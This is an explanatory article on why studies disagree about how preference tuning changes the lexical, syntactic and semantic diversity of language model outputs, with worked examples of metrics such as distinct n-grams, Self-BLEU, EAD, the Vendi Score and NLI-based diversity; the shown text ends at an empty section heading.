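# Lexical and semantic diversity after preference tuning: why studies disagree

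## What preference tuning does to a model's outputs, and the two kinds of variety

Preference tuning is a late stage in training a large language model, in which the developer adjusts the model towards answers that people, or another model standing in for them, judged better than an alternative. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude went through it. It usually makes a model's outputs more alike, so sixteen answers to one request resemble each other more than sixteen answers from the same model before tuning. This matters little for factual questions. It matters more for story writing, for questions on which people reasonably disagree, and for any method that samples many attempts at a problem in the hope that one succeeds, since repeating the same attempt doesn't improve the chance of success.

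Studies disagree about which aspects of a model's outputs become more alike after preference tuning. The disagreement is hard to follow without knowing something about the training stages and the different meanings of "variety".

### From base model to chat model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible text, and it does so piece by piece. The pieces are tokens, which are words or fragments of words. As Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, set out, the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on everything before it:

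P(x₁ … xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

A base model has been trained only to predict text, using a very large body of it, and it continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may write an answer, or it may write five more questions, as on a page of a quiz. For any prompt, it assigns probabilities to the possible continuations, making some likely and most very unlikely. The variety of a model's outputs depends on how that probability is spread, and every later stage of training moves probability from some texts to others.

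To get a text out, a program draws one token at random in proportion to the probabilities, appends it, and repeats. Temperature is a setting that reshapes the probabilities before each draw. The program divides the model's raw score u for each token by the temperature t and then converts the scores to probabilities:

p(i) = exp(uᵢ / t) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / t)

At t = 1, tokens are sampled with the model's own probabilities. If two tokens have probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent at that setting, they have 94 and 6 per cent at t = 0.5, and 67 and 33 per cent at t = 2. Many programs also exclude the least likely tokens, for instance by sampling only from the smallest set whose probabilities add up to 95 per cent ("top-p" or nucleus sampling). Holtzman and colleagues introduced that method because the tens of thousands of improbable tokens together come up often enough to derail a text. Two models sampled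 at different settings can therefore differ in variety because of the settings alone.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next. The developer assembles prompts with example answers written by people or a stronger model, and trains the base model further to predict those answers. The training works as before but on a much narrower body of text, so the model takes on the range of its examples as well as their quality. Its answers can therefore become less varied before preference tuning begins. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found most of the loss of diversity at this stage in a model whose examples came from only two teacher models.

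Preference tuning starts from the SFT model and uses comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two answers and a verdict on which answer is better. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first trains a reward model, a network that gives a score r(x, y) to an answer y to a prompt x. The developer fits the scores to the verdicts so that a gap of 1 between two answers corresponds to judges choosing the higher-scoring one about 73 per cent of the time. The language model then generates answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, often PPO (proximal policy optimization), shifts probability towards those that score well. A penalty with weight β grows as the model drifts from the SFT model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for this penalty: the reward model is accurate only on texts like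 those it was trained on, and without the penalty the language model could collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in the same paper, aims at the same target without a separate reward model. Any tuned model implies a reward for each answer, equal to β times the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's probability under the tuned model and its probability under the SFT model. DPO uses this implied reward to train the language model directly to agree with the preference judgments. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and the update is larger for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. The pairs come from a fixed dataset, so training doesn't require sampling from the model.

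Both methods have the same theoretical optimum, and its formula explains why narrowing is to be expected:

π(y | x) ∝ π_SFT(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

If two answers are equally likely under the SFT model and their rewards differ by 1, a β of 1 gives them probabilities of 73 and 27 per cent in the tuned model, which matches the split among the judges. With a β of 0.1, the preferred answer becomes about 22,000 times as likely as the other, so a moderate majority preference among the judges becomes near-unanimity in the model's outputs. Small values are normal in practice, and Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) used 0.05 in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. The formula is only a partial guide, because a real training run may not come near the optimum. When Kirk and colleagues tried a heavier penalty, which should have preserved variety, the answers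 to a given prompt became less varied.

Some recent model families add a further stage. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) named it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in *Tülu 3* and ran it after DPO. A program checks each output and gives the model a fixed reward of 10 if the final number in a maths solution matches the known answer, or if a reply obeys a checkable instruction such as a required number of paragraphs. Otherwise the model receives nothing. RLVR doesn't compare pairs of answers and, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) points out, it uses neither the reward-model stage of RLHF nor the pairwise loss of DPO. Tülu 3 uses a reward model only to initialise an auxiliary network that estimates how much reward to expect.

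This is why RLVR does not count as preference tuning. A reward model can favour one of two correct solutions for its tone or length, whereas a checker gives both the same reward. RLVR can still narrow outputs. Under the formula above, answers with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities, but that depends on the penalty. Karouzos and colleagues report that the RL stage of Olmo 3, an open model family, has no penalty. A loss of variety that appears only after such a stage has a cause other than human preferences.

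### Form and content

Most of this literature uses a division from Tevet and Berant's *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020), which separates content diversity ("what to say") from form diversity ("how to say it"). The paper illustrates this with two sets of replies, written by crowdworkers, to someone who asks what they missed in the first 20 minutes. One set includes "Pretty much everything", "Nothing, really" and "Why do you even care?" The other includes "Not much", "It was pretty dull" and "Very little, it was uneventful". The wording varies in both sets, but the meaning varies only in the first.

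Diversity of form covers lexical diversity ("I feel fine" against "I feel very well") and syntactic diversity ("Someone took it from me" against "It was taken from me"). Diversity of content covers differences in sentiment, relevance and so on. *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (Guo, Shang and Clavel, 2025) uses the same scheme and places semantic diversity under content. Not all studies use the labels in the same way. Kirk and colleagues, for example, describe a count of distinct word sequences as a measure of syntactic diversity, though most others would call it lexical.

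Tevet and Berant observe that it is fairly easy to vary a text's form without changing its content, but almost impossible to vary its content without changing its form, because a different meaning nearly always needs different words. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) compared form-based with content-based diversity scores and found that they disagree.

Tevet and Berant concluded that temperature mostly changes the surface of a text. They had language models generate replies at 100 temperatures between 0.2 and 1.2, then asked people to rate how varied each set was. Where GPT-2 continued three-word prompts, a count of distinct word sequences had a rank correlation of 0.91 with temperature, compared with 0.79 for the human ratings. The same kind of count did poorly at telling apart sets that people had written to be high or low in content diversity. A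 correlation of 0.79 is still high, and the models were small by today's standards. Even so, raising the temperature of a repetitive model is more likely to change its phrasing than to produce new ideas.

The distinction between form and content depends on the task. In a film review, the content is presumably the opinion. In a maths problem, the answer is fixed, and Karouzos and colleagues treat variety in the solution strategy as the relevant kind.

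The mathematics of preference tuning doesn't inherently favour variety of wording over variety of meaning, or the reverse. An SFT model might give two opinions of a film, each in a polite and a blunt version, with all four equally likely. If judges reward only politeness, the polite versions become more likely while the opinions stay evenly split. If they reward only the opinion they prefer, it comes to dominate, in both polite and blunt versions. Real judgements mix the two, since the reward applies to a whole text and people rarely separate what they like about its style from what they like about its content.

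### One prompt or many

A second distinction is which texts a researcher compares. Kirk and colleagues measure per-input diversity by sampling 16 outputs for a single prompt, scoring the variety of that set, and averaging the scores over 500 prompts. They measure across-input diversity by taking one output for each of the 500 prompts and scoring the variety of that single set.

Suppose a model writes sixteen short stories from one prompt about a lighthouse. If fourteen of them have a lonely keeper who finds a message in a bottle, the model's per-input diversity is low. Now suppose it writes one story for each of 500 prompts, about a lighthouse, a divorce, a chess tournament and so on. If nearly all the stories open with the weather and close with a reconciliation at dawn, that lowers across-input diversity, even though the subjects differ.

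Per-input diversity and across-input diversity measure different things. A model that returned the same story every time for a given prompt, but a different one for each new prompt, would score zero on per-input diversity and could score very well on across-input diversity. Across-input diversity also includes variety that comes from the prompts. Stories about chess and about divorce will differ in vocabulary and subject almost whatever the model does, so the across-input score falls only when some pattern runs through everything the model writes.

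### The disagreement, and what a comparison isolates

Some studies find that preference tuning narrows wording and sentence structure more than meaning. On this account, a tuned model adopts a uniform style but can still express mostly the same range of ideas. Other studies find that vocabulary grows after tuning while meaning narrows, so the outputs become more like the second set of replies above, which phrase one message in many ways. If only style has narrowed, asking for a different style might restore much of the lost variety. But if meaning has narrowed while vocabulary has grown, a reader who looks for repeated phrases will find few and may conclude that nothing is wrong.

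Studies disagree partly because they do not all measure the effect of the same training. Many compare a base model with the chat model its developer released. The chat model has gone through SFT, preference tuning and, in newer families, RLVR, and the researcher may also phrase the prompt differently for each model. A difference between the two therefore reflects post-training as a whole and could have arisen entirely in SFT.

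A narrower comparison is between an SFT model and the preference-tuned model trained from it. Kirk and colleagues compare a PPO model with its SFT starting point in this way. Guo and colleagues make both kinds of comparison. They compare base and instruction-tuned versions of six model families, and they follow one family, OLMo, stage by stage. Karouzos and colleagues use Olmo 3, whose developers released the model after each training stage. They also include versions trained directly from the base model by reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, without SFT or preference data.

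Even the narrower comparison does not isolate the effect of preference tuning, because how much variety tuning can remove depends on how much remains after SFT. A model labeled "SFT" may also have been through more than one round of it. In Olmo 3, the SFT stage for the ordinary chat models starts from a model already trained with SFT on long reasoning traces, so the chat models' variety before preference tuning reflects two rounds of SFT.

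## How variety in wording and sentence structure is measured

Measures of lexical diversity mostly count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens, such as single words (unigrams) or pairs (bigrams). Measures of syntactic diversity parse each text and compare the grammatical structures. Neither kind measures variety in meaning, which requires methods based on embeddings, inference or execution. Counting and parsing take little computation and no human judges, but several factors besides the variety a researcher wants to measure can affect the scores.

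### Distinct n-grams

The simplest measure divides the number of distinct n-grams in a set of texts by the total number:

Unique-n = distinct n-grams / all n-grams

The same ratio is often called Distinct-n, and a score of 1 means that no n-gram repeats. For single words, it is the type-token ratio. Guo and colleagues note that child-language researchers adopted this measure decades ago because a low value might indicate a limited vocabulary.

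The sentences "The boy lost his dog", "A child's puppy went missing" and "His pet hound disappeared" report one event in three wordings. The sentences "The boy lost his dog", "The boy sold his dog" and "The boy saved his dog" report three different events in nearly the same words.

| n-gram length | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 of 14 (0.93) | 7 of 15 (0.47) |
| 2 | 11 of 11 (1.00) | 8 of 12 (0.67) |
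| 3 | 8 of 8 (1.00) | 9 of 9 (1.00) |
| Average | 0.98 | 0.71 |

In Set B, "the boy" and "his dog" each occur three times, and the other six bigrams occur once each. Set A therefore scores higher, which is correct for a measure of wording but would be wrong for a measure of ideas, because the ideas in Set B are more varied.

The choice of n affects the score. The verb is in the middle of each sentence in Set B, so every trigram contains it, and changing that one word makes all nine trigrams distinct. Longer n-grams are more sensitive to small edits, so their scores reach the maximum sooner. Guo and colleagues average over lengths 1 to 3, and Kirk and colleagues and Karouzos and colleagues average over lengths 1 to 5. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, use only length 4, at which both sets above would score 1.

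The ceiling also appears in real data. Kirk and colleagues found that their SFT model's summaries of a single post scored about as high on distinct n-grams as summaries that each covered a different post. They thought this was because the model's scores were already near the maximum.

### Self-BLEU

Researchers in machine translation developed BLEU to score how far a translation overlaps with reference translations. For each n from 1 to 4, it takes the share of the text's n-grams that also occur in a reference. It then takes the geometric mean of the four shares and lowers the result if the text is shorter than the references. Self-BLEU does without outside references and scores each output against the other outputs for the same prompt. Sumita, Iwata and Tanaka (2026), in *Controlling the Diversity–Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models*, subtract it from 1, so that higher values mean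 more variety:

diversity = 1 − (1/M) Σₘ BLEU(yₘ ; the other M − 1 outputs)

They use M = 10 outputs per prompt.

The dog sentences are too short for the full formula, but a version limited to words and bigrams shows how it works. Four of the five words in "The boy lost his dog" occur in the other two sentences of Set B, and so do two of its four bigrams. Its score is √(0.8 × 0.5), or about 0.63. The other two sentences get the same score, so the diversity of Set B is about 0.37. No bigram in Set A occurs in more than one sentence, so Set A gets the full 1. With n up to 4, both sets would get 1, because the sentences in Set B share no trigram and a single zero makes the geometric mean zero. (Many programs add a small constant to avoid this.)

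Self-BLEU compares outputs only with one another, so a phrase repeated twenty times in one output does not raise the score unless another output also contains it. A distinct n-gram count penalises repetition both within and across outputs. Self-BLEU also depends on the number of outputs, M, because each extra output is another reference that the others might match. Computation grows with the square of M, and *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (Liu, Sabour and colleagues, 2022) describes Self-BLEU as extremely time-consuming.

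### Length bias and the expectation-adjusted count

The distinct n-gram ratio falls as texts get longer, even if nothing else about them changes. If a program draws words at random from a vocabulary of 1,000, all equally likely, the first 100 draws give about 95 distinct words, a ratio of 0.95. After 1,000 draws there are only about 632 distinct words, a ratio of 0.63. The longer text looks a third less varied, even though the vocabulary and procedure are the same.

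In the 1940s, psychologists studying children's speech found that talkative children scored worse on the ratio of distinct words to total words, because every word adds to the total but repeated words don't add to the distinct count. This matters for preference tuning because, as Kirk and colleagues point out, RLHF models tend to write longer answers. An uncorrected ratio could make longer answers look like a loss of vocabulary.

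Liu and colleagues proposed dividing the number of distinct words by the number one would expect for a text of that length, instead of by the length itself. They call the result the expectation-adjusted distinct score (EAD). The expected number comes from the random draws described above, with a vocabulary of V words and a text of C words:

1. The chance that a single draw misses a particular word is (V − 1)/V.
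2. The chance that all C draws miss it is ((V − 1)/V)^C.
3. The chance that the word turns up at least once is therefore 1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C.
4. Adding this up over all V words gives the expected number of distinct words.

If N is the number of distinct words actually observed, then

EAD = N / ( V · [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C] )

With V = 1,000, the denominator is about 95 for 100 words and about 632 for 1,000 words. Both random texts now score 1, so text length no longer biases the score.

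The formula assumes that all words are equally likely, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge is an idealisation. The true expectation would require the probability that each word never appears at any position, which they could not calculate efficiently and which would differ between kinds of text. They used the uniform case as an upper bound and hypothesised that the expected count for real text stays roughly proportional to it. In sets of 2,000 sentences from film subtitles, the plain ratio fell sharply as sentences got longer, while EAD stayed roughly level. On Twitter data, EAD fell too. Liu and colleagues suggest that Twitter's length limit leads people to pack more into a short text, and they recommend checking how the score behaves on the training data before relying on it. They are more cautious than *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026),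 which describes EAD as robust and length-independent.

Liu and colleagues also compared both scores with human ratings of ten dialogue systems. Two of the systems had the same plain score, but their replies averaged 9.9 and 8.7 words. The system with longer replies had both the higher EAD score and the higher human rating. Across all ten systems, the rank correlation with the ratings was 0.42 for the plain score and 0.62 for EAD on one dataset, and 0.62 and 0.65 on the other. Some of this agreement comes from the instructions, which told raters to allow for length and not simply count distinct words.

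The formula also implies that the correction does little at the scale of most preference-tuning studies. Liu and colleagues suggest a vocabulary of 30,522, the size of the language model BERT's. For 16 outputs of 50 tokens each, or 800 tokens in all, the expected number of distinct tokens is then about 790, so the correction changes the score by little more than 1 per cent. But in ordinary English, words such as "the" and "his" recur many times in 800 words. At this scale, EAD on single words is therefore almost the same as the plain ratio and keeps most of its bias against long texts.

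For long n-grams, the bias can instead favor longer outputs. Karouzos and colleagues set V to the size of the model's token vocabulary for every n from 1 to 5, although the number of possible five-token sequences is vastly larger. If 16 outputs of 500 tokens never repeat a five-token sequence, they contain roughly 8,000 distinct sequences. With V = 30,522, the formula gives an expected count of about 7,040, so the score is 1.14. Sixteen outputs of 50 tokens with equally little repetition would score 1.01. Karouzos and colleagues cap the score at 1, which limits this effect.

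An average over several lengths can therefore be biased in either direction, depending on the texts. Karouzos and colleagues report that output length does not explain how their models rank on diversity. Kirk and colleagues, however, saw no meaningful differences in diversity in initial tests of instruction-following models, and suspected that the metrics work best on outputs about a sentence long. Their main diversity results come from short summaries.

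### Loops, rich vocabulary and the number of outputs

Language models sometimes repeat the same sentence over and over, and base models sampled at low temperature are especially prone to it. Suppose a model writes 16 outputs of 100 words, each a ten-word sentence repeated ten times, and no two outputs share a word. Together they contain 160 distinct words out of 1,600, a ratio of 0.10. Suppose another model writes 16 outputs of 100 words with no repeated words within an output, but eight are copies of one text and eight are copies of another, and the two texts share no words. This set has 200 distinct words out of 1,600, a ratio of 0.125, so the set with two different texts scores higher than the set with sixteen. EAD does not change the order, because the two sets are the same length. Self-BLEU reverses the order, giving the repeated sentences a diversity of 1 and the copied texts a diversity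 of 0.

A pooled count thus combines repetition within each output with repetition between outputs, though per-input diversity concerns only repetition between outputs. A model that repeats itself less within each answer after tuning will score higher on EAD even if its answers are no more different from each other. This could cause errors in any comparison that includes a base model.

Vocabulary within each output has a similar effect. Suppose one model writes two answers of 100 words, each with 50 distinct words, and half of each answer's vocabulary also appears in the other. The pair has 75 distinct words out of 200, a ratio of 0.375. Another model uses 80 distinct words per answer, again with half shared, so its pair has 120 distinct words and a ratio of 0.60. The answers overlap to the same degree in both pairs, so the second ratio is higher only because each answer has a richer vocabulary.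 The creativity paper of 2026 applies EAD to a single text as a measure of this lexical richness. A rise in EAD on a pool of outputs may therefore come from richer vocabulary within outputs, greater differences between them, or both.

Variety in wording or sentence structure is not in itself a sign of quality. Guo and colleagues measured OLMo at intervals during pretraining and found exceptionally high lexical diversity at the start, when the untrained model produced random tokens.

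The number of outputs in the pool matters for the same reason as length. If a model returns identical answers with no repeated words, two of them have a distinct-word ratio of 0.5 and sixteen have a ratio of 0.06. Shypula and colleagues noticed a related problem with a score of their own, which counts different working programs and divides by the number of programs. It became unreliable when they restricted the count to working programs, since the number of these varied. They switched to averaging over pairs:

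diversity = (2 / K(K − 1)) Σ d(yᵢ, yⱼ), summed over all pairs of the K outputs

They calculate lexical diversity the same way, by applying EAD to two outputs at a time. With K = 32 outputs there are 496 pairs per prompt, and more outputs would add pairs without making any pair longer. But scoring in pairs compresses the scale, since two identical answers with no internal repetition still score about 0.5.

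Guo and colleagues deal with length differently. They take one output for each of 10,000 prompts, pool the n-grams of each length, and draw 40,000 at random before calculating Unique-n. Every model then has the same denominator, so longer outputs don't lower the ratio. They use a single global ratio instead of the common moving-window average because a window can miss phrases that recur across texts.

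The sampling also makes the score much less sensitive to repetition within a single output, because 40,000 n-grams from 10,000 outputs is only about four per output. If a 300-word story is a ten-word sentence repeated 30 times, its plain ratio is about 0.03. Four n-grams drawn from it at random would include about 3.4 different ones, a ratio of about 0.86. So the method of Guo and colleagues mainly detects phrases that recur across stories, while the pooled count that Karouzos and colleagues use also detects repetition within a story. Papers report both results as "lexical diversity". Ratios from samples of different sizes aren't comparable either, since a sample of 40,000 n-grams has a lower ratio than a sample of 4,000 from the same texts.

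### Sentence structure

Kirk and colleagues call their EAD score "syntactic", while Karouzos and colleagues call EAD "lexical". The dog sentences suggest that "lexical" is the better label, because the three sentences in Set B have exactly the same grammatical structure, yet their distinct n-gram ratio averages 0.83 over lengths 1 to 5. A reader who compares the two studies by their labels would contrast a "syntactic" loss in one with a "lexical" gain in the other, although both used variants of the same count.

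Guo and colleagues measure structure by parsing each sentence into a dependency tree, in which every word is a node attached to the word it depends on. In "The boy lost his dog", "boy" and "dog" depend on "lost", "the" depends on "boy", and "his" depends on "dog". They label each node with its part of speech and ignore the word itself.

It then compares trees with the Weisfeiler-Lehman graph kernel, a method for scoring how alike two networks are. The method relabels every node in rounds. In each round, a node's new label combines its old label with those of its neighbours, so after one round a label might mean "pronoun attached to a noun", and after two it describes a larger part of the tree. The more labels two trees have in common over all the rounds, the more similar they are. Guo and colleagues average the resulting distance over all pairs of the n sentences:

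syntactic diversity = (2 / n(n − 1)) Σ WL(sᵢ, sⱼ), summed over all pairs

Set B scores zero because "lost", "sold" and "saved" are all verbs in the same position, so the three trees are identical. Set A does not score zero. Its first and last sentences look fairly similar before any relabelling, since each part of speech in "His pet hound disappeared" has a counterpart in "The boy lost his dog". After one round, the only label that still matches is the pronoun attached to a noun. The verbs no longer match, because the one in the longer sentence has two nouns attached and the one in the shorter sentence has only one.

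Wording and sentence structure can vary quite independently. Across the models and tasks that Guo and colleagues tested, the correlation between lexical and syntactic diversity was only 0.13. A fall in one is therefore weak evidence of a fall in the other, and a study that measures only n-grams barely tests sentence structure.

An average distance also can't show which structures a model leaves out, so Guo and colleagues compared the trees in model-written stories with those in human stories. For all six instruction-tuned models, more than 99 per cent of the model's trees fell within the range of the human ones (precision). The share of human trees that fell within the model's range (recall) was lower, from 35 per cent for Llama to 75 per cent for Qwen. Phrases made of two adverbs and a preposition, such as "right along with", appeared in the human stories but not in the models'. The models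 overused other patterns, such as the one in "carvings and symbols that".

### Program structure

For code, the counterpart of the dependency tree is the abstract syntax tree, the structure that a programming language's parser builds from a program. A loop is a node, and the instructions inside it are nodes below it. Programs that differ only in their variable names do the same thing in the same way, so Shypula and colleagues first replace all names with standard ones. The remaining differences are structural, such as one program using a loop where another calls itself repeatedly.

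They then list every subtree of height 4, meaning every fragment of the tree four levels deep, and compare two programs by the familiar ratio:

distance = distinct subtrees in both programs together / all subtrees in both programs

Karouzos and colleagues credit their subtree measure to Shypula and colleagues, but they calculate it in another way. They include subtrees of every height up to 4 and use the Jaccard distance:

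distance = 1 − (subtrees in common / subtrees in either program)

If two programs each have ten subtrees, with no repeats within either program, and share six, they have 14 distinct subtrees out of 20, so the first formula gives 0.70. The second gives 1 − 6/14, or about 0.57. For two identical programs, the first formula gives 0.5 and the second gives 0. A score of 0.55 therefore means near-duplicates under the first formula, but under the second it means programs that share less than half of their combined structure.

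The studies also differ in which programs they count. Karouzos and colleagues compare only programs that parse and pass their tests. The main comparison by Shypula and colleagues includes failed programs, and a separate analysis covers only valid ones. A model that fails in many different ways can look structurally diverse when failed programs are included and lose that advantage when they are excluded.

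## How variety in meaning is measured

Researchers have measured semantic diversity using the vectors a neural network assigns to texts, a classifier's prediction of whether one text follows from another, the output of a program when it runs, and the judgment of another language model. These are all proxies for meaning, and several are also affected by style.

### Average Sentence-BERT distance

An embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that a neural network produces for a text. Sentence-BERT is a version of the language model BERT that its developers trained further on judging how similar two sentences are, so that sentences with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Karouzos and colleagues compute a vector e for each of the K outputs to a prompt and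 subtract the average cosine from 1:

Sentence-BERT distance = 1 − (2 / K(K − 1)) Σ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ), summed over all pairs

Identical outputs score 0, and outputs whose vectors are all at right angles to each other score 1. Answers to the same prompt rarely score near 1 because they share a subject. Even the base model that Karouzos and colleagues tested averaged only 0.54 on story prompts and 0.15 on algebra problems, so scores from different tasks aren't comparable.

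An average over pairs also doesn't show how the differences are spread. If 15 of 16 outputs are identical and one is unrelated to the rest, 15 of the 120 pairs have a distance of 1 and the average is 0.125. The average is also 0.125 if every output differs slightly from every other, with a distance of 0.125 for each pair. The distinction matters to someone who wants a range of story ideas.

### Vendi Score

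The Vendi Score uses the same cosines to estimate how many effectively different outputs a set contains. The calculation has four steps:

1. Arrange the cosines in a K × K table, with 1s on the diagonal because every output is identical to itself.
2. Divide every entry by K.
3. Find the table's K eigenvalues λ, which add up to 1 and show how the outputs divide among independent directions.
4. Take the exponential of their entropy: VS = exp(−Σ λ ln λ).

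For 16 identical outputs, every entry in the divided table is 1/16. All the outputs lie in one direction, so one eigenvalue is 1 and the other fifteen are 0. The entropy is 0, so the score is exp(0) = 1, or one effective output. For 16 unrelated outputs, the table has 1/16 on the diagonal and 0 everywhere else, so all 16 eigenvalues are 1/16. The entropy is ln 16, or about 2.77, and the score is 16.

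| 16 outputs | Average distance | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|
| All identical | 0 | 1 |
| Fifteen identical, one unrelated | 0.125 | 1.26 |
| Every pair slightly different | 0.125 | 1.97 |
| Two unrelated groups of eight identical outputs | 0.53 | 2 |
| Four unrelated groups of four identical outputs | 0.80 | 4 |
| All unrelated | 1 | 16 |

The Vendi Score distinguishes between highly varied sets better than average distance, which rises only from 0.80 to 1 when the number of different outputs goes from four to sixteen. But its "effective number" is not a count of ideas. Sixteen versions of one plot with small differences throughout can score 1.97, higher than the 1.26 for a set with one truly different story.

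Karouzos and colleagues point out that they calculate their Vendi Score and Sentence-BERT distance from the same cosine similarities, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

### Topic, tone and format

A text's vector reflects its subject, tone and layout as well as its ideas. A polite paragraph and a blunt bulleted list that give the same advice may have vectors further apart than two polite paragraphs that give different advice. If preference tuning brings all of a model's answers into one tone and layout, the distance between their vectors can fall even though the advice is as varied as before. A base model that sometimes ignores the prompt and writes about something else will also have a high distance between its answers for that reason alone.

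*Creativity Has Left the Chat* (Mohammadi, 2024) compares the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with its chat version. Each model invented 100 customers and wrote their reviews of a coffee machine that connects to a smartwatch. Mohammadi embedded every sentence with Sentence-BERT and clustered the vectors, which gave 14 clusters for the base model and 6 for the chat model. Some of the chat model's clusters consist of sentences built around emojis or the phrase "highly recommend", so the embeddings evidently grouped sentences partly by format and tone.

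Shypula and colleagues are also concerned that developers usually train and test models like Sentence-BERT on human-written text, whereas diversity studies apply them to text from language models of very different quality. When they used CodeBERTScore, a similar measure for code, the Llama 3.1 base model looked the most diverse of three versions, although very few of its programs worked.

A fall in Sentence-BERT distance after tuning could therefore mean fewer ideas, a more uniform style, or fewer broken and off-topic outputs. Having a model rewrite all the outputs in the same plain style before embedding them could separate these explanations, though this might also remove some content.

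### A wording measure labelled "semantic"

Mohammadi's second experiment measures similarity in wording, but Mohammadi presents the results as evidence of lost semantic diversity. The base and chat models each continued the phrase "Grace Hopper was" (Hopper was a pioneer of computer programming) 200 times, with up to 128 tokens each time. The average similarity between outputs was 0.16 for the base model and 0.35 for the chat model.

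The similarities are computed with TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which turns each text into a vector with one entry for every word in the collection. An entry is larger when the word is frequent in that text and rare in the others. Two texts with no words in common have a similarity of exactly 0, even if they are paraphrases like "The boy lost his dog" and "A child's puppy went missing". "The boy lost his dog" and "The boy sold his dog" have a cosine similarity of 0.8 on plain word counts, because four of their five words match. So the rise from 0.16 to 0.35 shows that the chat model repeated more of the same words across its outputs, which is lexical narrowing.

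Mohammadi designed the experiment to test whether the models could state the same facts in different words and sentence structures, which Tevet and Berant's scheme would classify as diversity of form. He also embedded the 200 outputs with Sentence-BERT, but reports the result only as a plot, in which the chat model's outputs form four clusters and the base model's are scattered. The plot uses t-SNE, which reduces hundreds of dimensions to two. This method keeps neighbouring points together but doesn't preserve the distances between clusters, so the plot can't show how large the difference between the models is.

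The invented customers are better evidence for a loss of content. The chat model's customers had only three nationalities and six of the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types, and all were between 28 and 35 years old. The base model's customers had all 16 types and ranged from under 10 to nearly 70. Counting these attributes needs no embeddings, and the result doesn't depend on phrasing. The chat model's reviews also scored as almost uniformly positive, but the sentiment score adds up ratings of individual words, which pushes longer reviews towards the extremes. The chat model's reviews were about four times as long as the base model's (457 characters against 109).

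In a third experiment, Mohammadi measured the entropy of the model's five most likely next tokens, which he calls syntactic diversity. It averaged 1.48 bits for the base model and 0.96 for the chat model. The chat model's token choices were therefore more predictable, but this measure gives little information about sentence structure.

### Entailment and contradiction

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one statement follows from another (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction), or does neither (neutral). "The film was dull" entails "The film wasn't exciting" and contradicts "The film was thrilling". An NLI classifier gives a probability for each relation. Karouzos and colleagues use these probabilities to score every pair of outputs in both directions:

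s(i, j) = ½ [P(i entails j) − P(i contradicts j) + P(j entails i) − P(j contradicts i)]

NLI diversity = 1 − the average of s over all pairs

Paraphrases have an s near 1, so a set of paraphrases scores near 0. Unrelated statements score about 1, and two statements that contradict each other score about 2.

The middle of this scale is hard to interpret because an even split of opinion scores almost the same as a set of unrelated texts. If eight of 16 film reviews read "It was wonderful" and the other eight read "It was dreadful", 56 of the 120 pairs agree and 64 contradict each other, so the average of s is −0.07 and the diversity is 1.07. Sixteen unrelated remarks would score about 1.

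Stories raise a further difficulty, because two stories with the same plot can contradict each other in their details. If the lighthouse keeper is an old man in one and a young woman in the other, the classifier may label the pair a contradiction, which raises the diversity score even though the idea is the same.

NLI models learn from single sentences, so Karouzos and colleagues compare two outputs one sentence at a time, pairing the first with the first, the second with the second, and so on. Two answers that make the same three points in a different order will look mostly unrelated. A pleasantry at the start of one answer causes the same problem because it moves every later sentence down by one.

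Mistakes can also raise NLI diversity. Karouzos and colleagues tested reasoning models with the chain of reasoning they normally write before answering switched off. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the NLI diversity of the final answers rose from 0.70 to 0.87, while Sentence-BERT distance stayed the same and accuracy fell. They concluded that the models were producing varied wrong answers rather than varied solutions. On questions about contested values, they could not tell whether contradictions between answers reflected a range of opinions or incoherence.

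Another way to use entailment is to sort the answers into clusters. Two answers go into the same cluster if each entails the other. If p is the share of answers in a cluster, then

semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p, summed over all clusters

Suppose a model answers the question "Where was she born?" 16 times, with eight answers meaning New York, four Boston and four Chicago. The semantic entropy is about 1.04, and its exponential, about 2.8, is the effective number of distinct answers. Semantic entropy is 0 if all the answers mean the same thing and ln 16 if they all differ. Researchers introduced it to detect questions on which a model is unsure of the answer. If outputs had a cosine similarity of 1 within a cluster and 0 across clusters, the Vendi Score would equal the exponential of the semantic entropy. Unlike the Vendi Score, semantic entropy treats any two answers as either the same or different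 in meaning.

Clustering by mutual entailment suits short factual answers, but the test is strict. "She was born in New York in 1906" entails "She was born in New York", but the second doesn't entail the first, so the two answers fall into separate clusters. Two 300-word stories almost never entail each other, so nearly every story would be its own cluster, and the score would be close to its maximum even if all the stories had the same plot. The classifier can also be inconsistent, matching A with B and B with C but not A with C. The clusters then depend on the order of the comparisons.

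NoveltyBench, a 2025 benchmark, uses a looser criterion. Its developers trained a classifier to recognise functionally equivalent outputs, and the score is the number of groups that result. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, object that this classifier is only 79 per cent accurate. If another measure agrees with its labels, that may show only that two models agree.

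### Running programs

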